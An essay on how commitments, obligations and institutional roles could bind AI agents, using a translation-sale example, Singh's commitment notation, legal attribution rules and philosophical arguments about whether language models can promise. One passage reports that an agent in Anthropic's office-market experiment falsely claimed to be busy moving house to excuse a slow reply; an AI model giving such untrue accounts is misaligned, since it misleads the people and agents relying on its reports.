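# Commitments, Obligations and Institutional Roles Among AI Agents

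## What it would mean for AI agents to be bound to each other

An AI agent is a software system that pursues tasks by taking actions and exchanging messages. Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write plausible continuations of the text it receives. Companies and individuals use agents to search, negotiate, order and pay for them, and sometimes the other party is also an agent. The two agents then make offers, accept them and promise delivery by a date, much as people in business do. Between people, such words create debts and duties. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have each worked out some of the conditions under which the same words would do so between AI agents, but their accounts are hard to combine.

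### Agents and their principals

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which is based on a language model directing its own process and tool use. They treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Autonomy matters for promises because if an agent has to ask its owner before sending each message, the owner is really making the promises. Coherence over time matters because a promise made on Monday for Friday needs something that lasts until Friday. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, the threshold for autonomy is working with minimal human oversight and making consequential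 decisions without continuous user input.

A language model alone only writes text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers add to turn it into an agent: a profile that sets its role, a memory that can outlast a conversation, a way to split a task into steps, and tools, which are other software the model can operate. If a promise isn't saved in memory, the system may not bring it up when it is due.

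The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software systems that pursue goals for human principals. The word "principal" comes from law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a legal agent has authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. For example, if a shop sends a buyer to a trade fair, the buyer can make a purchase that the shop must pay for. The shop may have given the buyer that authority outright, the buyer's position may imply it, or the shop may have led the seller to believe the buyer had it. An AI agent can do the same job, but no legal system has yet recognised one as a legal person.

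AI developers use "principal" more loosely. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on a model, and the users. When one copy of Claude hands out work to others, it acts as their principal. When Claude negotiates with an AI agent that acts for somebody else, that agent is not its principal, and Claude should be courteous to it but need not follow its instructions. A promise from one agent to another is therefore slightly awkward, since it would give Claude a reason to act that comes from outside its own chain of command. The principal that matters for deciding who owes whom is the person or organisation at the top of that chain.

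Agents of different principals already deal with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and the answers became instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings in an office chat channel, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English, with no fixed negotiating procedure and no human approving anything. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees met and swapped the goods. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies using Amazon's software marketplace can also delegate buying to agents, giving them a budget and rules for choosing what to purchase.

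### One sale, three questions

Suppose a translation company runs a supplier agent, S, and an online retailer runs a buyer agent, B. On Monday S tells B that it will deliver 1,000 translated product descriptions by Friday for $200, and B accepts. S spends $120 of the translation company's money on the work, leaving the company a profit of $80. Markets for this sort of work are close enough that *Diagon* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers can vary the market rules while AI agents produce, judge and trade the work.

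Someone who asks whether the deal is binding may be asking about status, performance or answerability. Status is about whether anything makes it true that S owes B the work. Performance is about whether S will do the work even when it would gain by not doing it. Answerability is about who has to put matters right if S does not deliver the descriptions by Friday.

The distinction hardly comes up with a human translator, because the same person promises to deliver by Friday, owes the work, does it, and gets the complaint if she forgets. In the case of S, a program sent the message, a company holds the money, and the program that was running on Monday may no longer be running on Friday.

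The wording of S's message does not settle whether it is binding. Anthropic ran its office market four times in parallel, having decided beforehand that only one run would count. In one of the other runs, every agent used the same model as in the real one and agents also closed deals, but nobody had to carry them out. The difference came from an arrangement among people, not from what the agents wrote. Calling S's message a promise does not settle the matter either, because the word has more than one meaning. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses Promise Theory, a framework for describing how independent parts of a system cooperate, in which a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that implies no obligation for anyone, whereas in everyday English a promise obliges the person who makes it. If S added that another agent will do the proofreading, that statement would fail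 as a promise in either sense. The other agent would owe nothing because, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) notes, one agent cannot directly commit another.

S's incentive to perform depends a good deal on when B pays. If B pays on delivery, S's side makes $80 by doing the work and nothing by not doing it, so B has little to fear. If B pays in advance, on Monday, S's side keeps $80 by doing the work and $200 by doing nothing. S may also gain a reason to drop the job later. Another customer might offer $300 on Wednesday for the same hours, and if that job also costs $120, switching to it would bring in $180 instead of $80. Or S's costs might rise to $230, so that finishing the job loses $30 even with B's payment. B can't predict S's behavior from these incentives alone, because it also depends on S's training and instructions. S might deliver at a loss, or miss a profitable deadline because it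 lost track of the job.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that others can treat such assurances only as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that do not constrain what the speaker does later. It reasons that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first, and that the agent may have no stable reputation to protect because people can start and stop agents at will. This argument concerns whether an agent will keep its promise, and leaves open whether the promise binds it. A bankrupt who promises to repay a loan still owes the money, even though the lender has little reason to rely on the promise.

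Lawyers have made the most progress on answerability. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states may adopt. Under Article 5, the absence of human review is not by itself a reason to deny that a contract is valid. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. S's message is therefore attributed to the translation company. Blycha and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had misinformed a customer was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

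In its model law, UNCITRAL assumes that existing contract law can apply when AI models transact on people's behalf, and adds only what is needed to remove obstacles. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap when it wrote after its experiment that policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet". But a model law has no force until a state enacts it, and this one mostly leaves the consequences to other law once a court has identified the person behind an action.

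### How the answers come apart

Without a deal, the translation company might still show off its software by running a script that picks up each new description from the retailer's website and posts a translation overnight. If the script had not missed a night in a year, the retailer would be right to expect tomorrow's batch. But it would have no complaint if the company switched the script off this evening, because neither would owe the other anything, however reliable the script had been.

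If the deal is back in place and the company shuts S down on Wednesday to save money, S will not translate anything. The company will still owe 1,000 descriptions by Friday, and may have to hire people to write them.

A message can be attributed to a company without binding the company to its terms. Suppose S mistakenly drops two zeros and offers the whole job for $2. Under Article 7, that message is still the company's. But Article 8, which states can leave out when they enact the Model Law, would prevent the retailer from relying on the message if the company could not reasonably have expected such an offer and the retailer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

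B's principal may also have a valid claim without knowing whom to bring it against. Whoever runs S might have taken the $200 in advance under a false name. Perhaps more often, there will be too many candidates, as when S runs on one firm's model, inside a second firm's product, for a third firm's customers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Lior to identify the principal by level of involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent's actions directly, and to accept that there may be several. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a registry of their own design, argue that the protocols agents now use with each other are of limited help here, because they can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

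S and B might both belong to the retailer, one handling translation and the other the catalogue. The $200 is then an entry in the retailer's internal accounts, and no court would hear a dispute about it, because a company cannot owe itself money. It still matters just as much whether S delivers by Friday. If S still owes B the work, that obligation must be something other than a legal debt.

Even if B can estimate how likely S is to deliver and knows whose money will cover the loss, it still matters whether S "owes" delivery, because S's side must then answer for a failure. Suppose S had written only that it *expected* to finish by Friday. The chance of delivery and the company behind S could be the same, but a late delivery would be a wrong forecast. After the original message, a late delivery is a violation, because S's side failed to do what it had committed to do, and the retailer has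 a right to ask for its money back.

The doubt has more force against the narrower idea that S *itself* owes something beyond what its principal owes. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and its drafters avoided even the word "decision" for what such a system produces. Blycha and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that nobody can put an AI system in jail, so it is unclear what enforcing a duty against it would mean. If that is right, "S owes B" is shorthand for a debt between two companies, but the companies may still need the shorthand. The retailer's engineers have to build B to record what S has undertaken, chase it on Thursday and stop chasing if the retailer cancels the order, so they need a working notion of what S owes B long before any court gets involved.

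### Commitments, obligations and roles

S's side owes the descriptions because of a deal, but duties can also come from other sources. A commitment is a relation in which one party owes another some action or result, usually once a condition holds. An obligation is a requirement that a rule places on a party, whether or not that party agreed to it. A role is a position in an institution that gives whoever fills it duties, permissions and powers.

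Suppose that S and B met on a marketplace whose rules require supplier agents to delete a customer's texts after delivery. S is obliged to delete them, even though it never told B it would. Suppose also that the marketplace appoints S as a certified reviewer, with the power to approve other agents' translations. S has that power while it holds the role, and so would any agent that replaced it. A rough way to distinguish the commitment, the obligation and the role is to look at how S could be released from each. B can release S from its commitment to deliver if the retailer has given B that authority. B cannot excuse S from the deletion rule unless the marketplace lets customers do so. The reviewer's duties pass to S's successor when S leaves the role.

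Roles also limit what others may demand. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a secretary, whom one can ask to bring coffee to a meeting but not to one's home. Similarly, B can ask a certified reviewer to check a translation but may not order it to cut the price.

### Why language models made this practical

Two programs can place and accept orders without any language model. Their designers decide in advance which messages exist and what each one does, so one can look up whether a given message commits the sender. Dignum and Dignum point out that earlier languages for software agents defined the meaning of requests, promises and commitments in this way, while today's agents mostly write ordinary prose, whose meaning the receiving model infers statistically. They imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has his agent ask the host's agent what time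 the visitor will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent can look it up, and doesn't want it to ask the visitor on his behalf and give his request as the reason. Older agent languages had separate message types for a request to look something up and a request to ask someone else, but in prose the two can look identical.

S's statement has the same weakness. "We can get these to you by Friday" might be an estimate, an offer or a promise. B's model will interpret it one way on Monday, and S's model may interpret it differently when it rereads the exchange on Thursday.

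Prose became the common medium because it is flexible. Bădică and colleagues describe natural language as a universal medium for coordination between agents, and between agents and people, though they warn that its ambiguity brings back the misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to prevent. Agents can start bargaining in prose even if their owners have never agreed on a message format. They can also write what reads like a sincere promise as easily as any other text, whatever the facts. In Anthropic's office market, one agent excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into its new place. The claim was false, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human writing online. In the same conversation, the agents agreed that one employee would spend a day with another's dog, and the day took place because the two employees kept to the arrangement.

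## Commitments as relations between a debtor and a creditor

The retailer's engineers need a way for B to record what S has committed to do. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how independently built programs interact, have worked on this since the 1990s. They write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), which means that x, the debtor, owes it to y, the creditor, that u will hold if r holds. S's offer on Monday becomes C(S, B, accept, deliver), so if B accepts, S owes B 1,000 translated descriptions by Friday.

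The notation comes from the computer scientist Munindar Singh and his colleagues. Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) gives each commitment a debtor, a creditor, a single condition to bring about and a "context group", the community in which the commitment arises. Chopra and Singh's *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (2009) splits the condition into r and u and leaves the group out of the formula. An unconditional commitment is then the special case in which r is already true.

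The group matters even when the formula omits it. In the translation example, the group would be the marketplace where S and B met. Its policies determine when a debtor may cancel a commitment and what happens afterwards, and Singh describes it as the "court of appeals" for disputes between debtor and creditor. He also treats the group as an agent, so S can have commitments to the marketplace as well as to B.

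In Singh's account, whether a commitment has been met depends on the world and not on anyone's opinion, unless the condition itself mentions an opinion. He distinguishes committing to make the sky green from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Likewise, S could commit to accurate translations or to translations that the retailer considers accurate. Under the second wording, the retailer could reject accurate translations.

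### Changing and ending a commitment

A commitment like S's offer starts out conditional. When r comes true, it becomes detached, and the debtor owes u outright. It is satisfied if u comes true, and violated if the debtor lets the deadline pass. If r never comes true, the commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong. It is released if the creditor lets the debtor off. In his course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) allows a debtor to satisfy a commitment before r comes true. If S sent all 1,000 descriptions before B had answered the offer, S would have satisfied its commitment, and B would not owe the $200.

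Agents move commitments between these states with six operations.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins to hold | The debtor |
| Discharge | u comes true and the commitment ends | The debtor, by bringing u about |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's policies |
| Release | The commitment ends without performance | The creditor or the group |
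| Delegate | Another agent becomes debtor | The debtor; in the 1999 version, the new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes creditor | The creditor, if the group's policies allow it, or the group |

Discharge, unlike the rest, usually requires more than a message. S can create or cancel a commitment by sending the right message, but it can discharge a commitment to deliver 1,000 descriptions only by delivering them.

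A debtor can create a commitment just by declaring it, though not everyone accepts this. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi held that the creditor must agree first, since otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming somebody. In a later review essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh replies that the creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor from it. He adds that an offer has some effect before anyone accepts it, because S is committed if B says yes, and a theory that starts the commitment at acceptance has no term for this. Singh's definition is simpler, but it treats a threat as a debt to the person under threat.

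Cancellation is harder to defend. Singh lets a debtor cancel at will, and a commitment that the debtor can end at any time doesn't seem to be a commitment. He answers that the group imposes the consequences. If a merchant cancels and refunds the customer because a tsunami destroyed its factory, a marketplace may not penalize the merchant. If the merchant cancels because prices have risen, the marketplace may revoke its credentials. S can therefore cancel on Wednesday to take the $300 job, but S would not be compliant. Singh counts a debtor as compliant only if it has discharged every detached commitment, so a debtor that cancels one fails the test, as does a debtor that violates one.

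### The sale, message by message

Software designers traditionally describe a sale as a fixed sequence of messages: request, quote, acceptance, goods, payment. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) instead specify what each message does to the commitments between the parties. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for buying goods over the internet. A fixed sequence would prevent a merchant from advertising with an unrequested quote, or from sending goods on trial before the customer had agreed to buy. A commitment protocol allows both. A run is complete as long as nobody has left an unconditional commitment unfulfilled.

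Suppose S offers to deliver by Friday for $200, due within a week of delivery. S also promises that if it is late, it will issue a $50 credit towards a later order by the following Monday. In the table, "accept" means B agrees to pay on those terms, and "late" means B accepted but S did not deliver by Friday. T is a translation agent that belongs to another company.

| Run | Event | Commitments in force afterwards |
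|---|---|---|
| All | Monday morning: S sends the offer | C(S, B, accept, deliver); C(S, B, late, credit) |
| All | Monday noon: B accepts | C(S, B, true, deliver); C(S, B, late, credit); C(B, S, deliver, pay) |
| On time | Thursday: S sends the descriptions | C(B, S, true, pay) |
| On time | Next Tuesday: B pays | None |
| Late | Friday ends without a delivery | C(S, B, true, credit) |
| Late | Monday ends without a credit | None; S has violated two commitments |
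| Delegated | Tuesday: S asks T to take over the job | No change since B accepted |
| Delegated | Tuesday: T tells B that it will deliver | C(S, B, true, deliver); C(T, B, true, deliver); C(S, B, late, credit); C(B, S, deliver, pay) |
| Delegated | Thursday: T sends the descriptions | C(B, S, true, pay) |
| Delegated | Next Tuesday: B pays S | None |

In the on-time run, Thursday's delivery satisfies S's main commitment and detaches B's commitment to pay. It also makes the commitment about the credit expire, because S can no longer be late. In the late run, B's commitment to pay expires on Friday night. If the descriptions arrive on Saturday, B owes nothing for them unless S and B make a new agreement.

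The delegated run follows Chopra and Singh's definition of delegation. T owes B the work only once T itself has written to B; S's request to T is not enough. S also remains committed unless it sends B a separate cancellation, so a single delivery satisfies both debtors, and if T misses Friday the retailer can still claim its $50 from S's side. Yolum and Singh define delegation differently, with a new commitment from the new debtor replacing the old one. Under that rule, the retailer could find on Wednesday that its only debtor was a company it had never heard of. A marketplace would do better to keep the original debtor committed unless the creditor agrees to the replacement.

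### Intentions, plans and burnt bridges

People also commit to a diet or a plan, and early AI research used the word in that way. A planning program was committed to a course of action once it had stopped considering alternatives, and in the 1970s some researchers designed planners to delay committing for as long as possible. Singh calls this kind of commitment psychological, as opposed to social commitment, which needs a creditor. If S decides to translate the shoes before the coats, it may stick to that order all week, but B has no grounds to complain if it switches on Wednesday.

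A debtor need not intend to do everything it owes. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger, but it can't intend to board all 120. Usually enough people miss the flight, and when they don't, the airline compensates those it leaves behind and still makes money on average. Conversely, S may intend to finish by Wednesday without owing B anything before Friday.

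Game theorists, following the economist Thomas Schelling, use "commitment" for a move that removes some of a player's own options, such as an army burning the bridge behind it. The translation company could make such a move by turning away all other work for the week, so that S had no $300 job to switch to. B would then have more reason to expect the descriptions. But the move alone would not make B a creditor. If S had never made B an offer, the company could start taking other customers again on Thursday, and B would have no right to object.

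### From private states to public effects

KQML and FIPA's agent communication language, the best-known early languages for software agents, defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Roughly, an agent informed another of a fact if it believed the fact and intended the other to come to believe it too. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) argue that such definitions don't suit agents built by different people, because their internal states are hidden. B can't see whether S intends to deliver, so if an offer required that intention, B could never be sure that it had received one.

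Singh thinks it is plainly wrong to define commitments in terms of mutual belief, as some researchers have tried to do. Under such a definition, the seller believes that it will deliver, the buyer believes that the seller believes this, the seller believes that the buyer believes it, and so on without end. A doubt at the hundredth level would end the mutual belief, yet nobody supposes that it would release the seller from the commitment. Agents that exchange messages over a network with unpredictable delays also generally can't reach mutual belief at all, since the sender of the last message doesn't know whether it has arrived.

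Singh instead defines a message by its public effect on what the parties owe each other. If a friend promises him a lift to the airport and doesn't appear, he can tell that the friend broke the promise without knowing why, even though the reason may excuse the friend.

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, takes the same approach for open settings such as the internet, where agents have different makers. Colombetti (2004), in *A commitment-based approach to agent communication*, extends it to every category in the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts, so that commitments account for assertions and requests as well as promises. Singh's essay treats an assertion, the least obvious case, as a commitment to stand by a claim. If S tells B that all its translators are native speakers, S is committed to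 that being true, whatever its model "believes".

However, public effects depend on shared conventions. Chopra and colleagues note that a "quote" can mean either the last price at which a share traded or an offer to sell. B can know what S has committed to only if both use the word the same way.

Dignum and Dignum observe that agents built on language models typically have no explicit mechanism for commitments. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose that the model translate ordinary sentences into formulas. In one of their examples, a team leader tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program). The system records C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h). If the leader misses the deadline, the system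 can create a new commitment to repair the failure, for instance by passing the work to someone else.

The example also shows how the translation can go wrong. The leader's 24 hours seem to start when she speaks, but the formula makes her commitment conditional on a submission and can easily be read as starting the 24 hours at that submission. Dam and colleagues had built the core of their individual agents but not yet the commitment system, so they had no results on how often such changes in meaning occur. Experiments are also needed to show whether a model then tracks a commitment correctly and drops it after a release.

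### When messages cross

Even when commitments are defined publicly, S and B each keep their own record of them, based on the messages they have seen, and messages can cross. Chopra and Singh work through several cases with a bookseller, and the same things can happen in the translation sale. Suppose S sends its offer, hears nothing and sends it again, and the repeated offer crosses with B's rejection. S saw the rejection last and concludes that there is no offer, while B saw the offer last and concludes that there is one. Both programs work as designed and agree on what "offer" and "reject" mean, yet B might now wait for translated descriptions that S has no plan to produce.

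Chopra and Singh call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment holds, the debtor does too. They don't require the reverse because, they argue, a debtor who wrongly thinks it owes something does no harm. That seems slightly hasty, since S could wrongly think it owes translations and spend $120 on them when nobody wants them.

Their remedy changes what the messages do. An offer has no effect if the same offer, or a better one, has already been in force. A rejection removes an offer and any weaker version of it, even if the offer has not yet arrived. S and B then both conclude that the offer is no longer in force, whichever message they saw last. To try again, S must improve the terms or put a new order number on the offer. Order numbers also help with repeat business. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) points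 out that each acceptance has to create a separate commitment, which should be identified by the information in the messages themselves rather than by an arbitrary label.

Acceptance and cancellation messages can also cross in transit. Chopra and Singh see no reason in principle to favour either side, so the protocol must specify beforehand which takes priority. If acceptance does, S must send B a new, unconditional commitment; if cancellation does, B must release S. A creditor that learns that r has come true must also tell the debtor, and a debtor that learns that u has come true must tell the creditor.

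Chopra and Singh prove that under these rules the agents are aligned once every message has arrived and every required notice has been sent. The proof assumes that the network loses no messages and delivers those from one agent to another in the order they were sent. The rules do not prevent cheating. Where acceptance takes priority, B could read the cancellation, accept anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed.

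Later work relaxes the assumptions about the network. An information protocol specifies what an agent must know before it can send a message and what new information the message creates, without fixing the order of messages. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, a buyer can pay only after requesting an item, but the payment may reach the seller before the request does, and the seller can ship on the basis of the payment. Duplicate messages do no harm because they add no information. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) automatically generates such protocols from a list of commitments, in a way that supports alignment.

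No protocol lets a seller determine whether a missing payment is delayed or was never sent. Chopra and colleagues handle this with a rule that sends the buyer a reminder every day, up to five times.

*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments and information protocols in one programming system. A programmer writes the commitments, the protocol and the agent's own decision rules. The software works out which messages the agent may send and which commitments have become detached, expired or violated. In the paper's example, a buyer, a seller and a bank carry out a sale that can unfold in 658 different ways. The seller's offer creates a commitment to ship and another, much like S's $50 credit, to refund the buyer if the seller fails to ship.

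The example shows why an agent needs both commitments and a protocol. A seller that only checks whether money has arrived will ship even if the payment came too late and the offer had expired. A seller that tracks commitments without a protocol might send both the goods and the refund. With both commitments and a protocol in place, the sale can still stall if the seller waits for payment while the buyer waits for the goods. Neither has violated anything, and the paper suggests that one of them may go first if it trusts the other or the sum is small enough.

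Azorus improves on the 1999 notation, but its evaluation is conceptual and its agents run on hand-written rules. It doesn't show that a language model would draft the right commitments or act on them. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) describes a newer system that lets the same agent program work through either messages or shared memory. Shared memory would give S and B a single record, but both would have to trust whoever ran it.

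### Why anyone should comply

S may have no reason to deliver even if S and B fully agree about what S owes. Singh regards this complaint as misguided because it assumes that agents would keep their commitments if nobody recorded them. Recording a commitment does not cause its violation, and without a record it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

This is a good defence of the notation, but it leaves enforcement to the group. At the end of the late run, S has missed both the delivery and the credit, and the protocol provides no further remedy. Adding a clause about missing the credit would only postpone the problem. What happens next depends on whether the marketplace can fine or expel the company behind S. The formula also assumes that S's message creates a debt in the first place, an assumption that philosophical theories of promising address.

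### Promise theory

The computer scientist Mark Burgess began developing promise theory in the mid-2000s, while working on the automated management of large computer networks. An administrator can declare that every machine ought to back up its files each night, but this has no effect on a machine that isn't set up to comply. Burgess concluded that an agent can promise only its own behaviour, so cooperation has to come from promises that agents make about themselves. S promises to supply the descriptions and B promises to accept them. The exchange needs both promises because S can't make B accept the descriptions. Each agent judges for itself whether the others have kept their promises.

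Chopra and Singh's rule that T owes B nothing until T has written to B fits Burgess's principle exactly, but the two theories differ over what S can take on when T does the work. C(S, B, true, deliver) requires only that the descriptions arrive, so S can be answerable for an outcome that T controls. On Burgess's account, S can promise to hire T, to check T's work and to redo it if necessary, but not that T will deliver. This describes more accurately what S controls, and an engineer trying to predict what will happen on Friday may well prefer it. But if S does everything it promised and T still fails, the retailer has nobody to claim against, and a retailer with 1,000 products to list will want to know who owes it the descriptions.

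## Whether an AI agent can make a promise

The formula C(S, B, accept, deliver) takes for granted that S's message can create a debt. A promise from one person to another does this, but many philosophers doubt that an AI agent can promise anything. Most of their doubts fit into one argument:

1. A speaker can promise only if it intends to take on an obligation.
2. It must understand that its words will affect what the hearer thinks.
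3. It must be able to recognise the promise as a reason to act.
4. It must be open to blame if it breaks the promise.
5. AI agents lack at least one of these four capacities.
6. Therefore, nothing that an AI agent writes is a promise.

Someone who argues that AI agents can promise has to show, for each of the four capacities, either that agents have it or that promising doesn't require it. A sceptic only has to show that agents lack one capacity that promising does require.

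### Searle's conditions

The first two premises owe a lot to John Searle, who in the 1960s listed the conditions under which saying "I promise" succeeds in making a promise. He treated a promise as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like giving an order or an apology.

| Searle's condition | Can S meet it when it offers B the translations? |
|---|---|
| Both parties know the language, are conscious of what they are doing, and are not joking or acting | Disputed, because of consciousness |
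| The words describe a future act of the speaker | Yes |
| The hearer wants the act, and the speaker believes this | The retailer wants it; whether S believes anything is disputed |
| It is not obvious that the speaker would do the act anyway | Yes |
| The speaker intends to do the act | Disputed |
| The speaker intends the words to create an obligation | Disputed |
| The speaker intends the hearer to recognise this from the meaning of the words | Disputed |
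| The words conventionally have this meaning | Yes |

The list includes the hearer's wants because they separate promises from threats, a distinction Singh's notation does not make. The intention to perform matters least, because people can promise insincerely. For such cases, Searle required only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention. S's offer could still be a promise if S never meant to deliver, but not if S had no intention to be bound.

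### Intention

Some sceptics raise objections that apply to everything a language model says, not only to its promises. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. S's offer would then not even mean that the descriptions will arrive by Friday. Reto Gubelmann concluded in 2024 that language models can't perform speech acts "for now". According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), he is among those who hold that the models form no intentions, and he also stresses that they have no interests of their own.

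The philosophers Green and Michel suggest that a speaker needs only an objective, not an intention. An objective is easier to attribute to a trained system because some intentions may require consciousness. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that found internal states in models representing a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. Researchers could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by intervening on those states. So S may well have something like an intention to translate. An intention to *owe* B a translation is more complicated, and the researchers did not test for one.

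In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) expects that nobody will be able to identify a model's intentions from its internal activity for the foreseeable future. He points out that methods for detecting a model's beliefs have failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. Williams and Bayne are more hopeful because later researchers made two models treat false statements as true by shifting their internal activity in one direction. Both findings concern belief, so neither side has much direct evidence about the intention to take on an obligation.

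### The hearer's mind

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, allows that language models may have intentions, but denies that they can have intentions about what somebody thinks. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. For example, old records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The figures fit both the explanation that prayer causes rain and the explanation that people pray because of droughts, which tend to end in rain anyway.

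Tiehen argues that language models learn only statistics, so they don't understand causes. Understanding minds means understanding causes, for instance that fear makes people run away. A speech act requires the speaker to aim at an effect on the hearer's mind. On this argument, a language model can write "We will deliver by Friday" but can't promise it.

One objection is that language models do well on tests of this ability. On questions about what one person thinks another believes a third wants, and so on through six levels, GPT-4 answered 93% correctly and human adults 82%. Tiehen replies that words such as "believes" appear in the training text, so a model can learn which sentences usually follow them without inferring mental states. He also argues that if models understood minds, they would constantly use that understanding to plead, threaten and lie in pursuit of their goals, and he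 finds little evidence that they do.

This reply is weaker for agents than for chatbots. The agents in Anthropic's office market spent their time trying to change what others would accept. An agent that learns by trial and error also sees the effects of its own actions, which teaches it more about causes than passive text does, though Tiehen doubts that being able to act would guarantee causal understanding. He also acknowledges that, on some theories, a speech act only has to express the speaker's own state of mind, so the speaker need not think about the hearer's.

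If B has no beliefs, there is a further problem, because even a human supplier who wrote to B would fail to produce a belief in it. On this view of speech acts, the supplier's promise would have to be addressed to someone at the retailer.

### Reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promise changes a person's reasons in two ways. It gives her a reason to do what she promised, and a second reason to disregard most competing considerations. So when another customer offers S $300 on Wednesday, S shouldn't weigh the extra profit against its promise at all. An engineer could give S a rule with that effect, but a sceptic would say that S would be following a mechanism rather than recognising a reason.

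Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to make the question testable. Someone committed to a norm will sometimes violate it, but she accepts criticism and tries to do better, whereas someone else may comply by habit without being committed. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has a normative commitment if and only if it can keep performing as well as its resources allow by changing how it thinks when its internal limits change. He calls this a meta-reflective capacity, and argues that the limits under which the system fails show how strong the commitment is.

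An experimenter could test whether S is committed to delivering by halving its working memory on Wednesday. If S began to keep a glossary, grouped similar products and delivered as much as the smaller memory allowed, that would suggest a commitment. If it carried on as before and lost track of 300 descriptions, that would count against one.

This test improves on arguing about hidden intentions, but passing it doesn't quite show that S made a promise. A chess program that searches less deeply as its clock runs down also adapts crudely to a tighter limit, but nobody thinks it owes anyone a win. S might also pass because it was committed to producing translations regardless of who wanted them. A promisor owes the act to a particular person, who can release the promisor from it. So the experimenter should also have B release S on Thursday and see whether S stops treating the delivery as owed.

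### Blame

Butlin and Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne discuss, hold that a speaker must be open to sanctions to make assertions. Others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must respond to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots meet the first two requirements but none meets the third. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. It responds to criticism but isn't harmed by it. Similarly, a marketplace can give S a bad rating and S's makers can retrain it, but the company, rather than S, loses the business.

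The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a wider practice that includes blame. In his account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment to defend the claim if someone challenges it, and others may hold her to what follows from it. She also needs an entitlement to the claim, which she has if her reasons are good enough. People in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. If S tells B that all its translators are native speakers, a scorekeeper could hold S to the claim that its French translator grew up speaking French, and could ask for evidence.

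Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's account to argue that language models supply sentences for people to score but keep no score themselves. Making the models more capable wouldn't help, because they lack a position in which others can challenge them, sanction them and withdraw their entitlements. If two agents exchange messages that no human takes up, Fenoglio thinks the exchange has no communicative standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. A marketplace that let B challenge S's claims and suspended S for false ones would be a start, although on his account the people who run the marketplace would still keep the score.

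### Partial speech acts and wider concepts

Williams and Bayne think that both sides draw too sharp a line. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, though she meets only some of the requirements for an adult assertion. They call this proto-assertion and think that current chatbots are capable of it, because chatbots defend their claims, explain them and withdraw them when corrected. Green and Michel object that promising, betting and appointing someone don't come in degrees.

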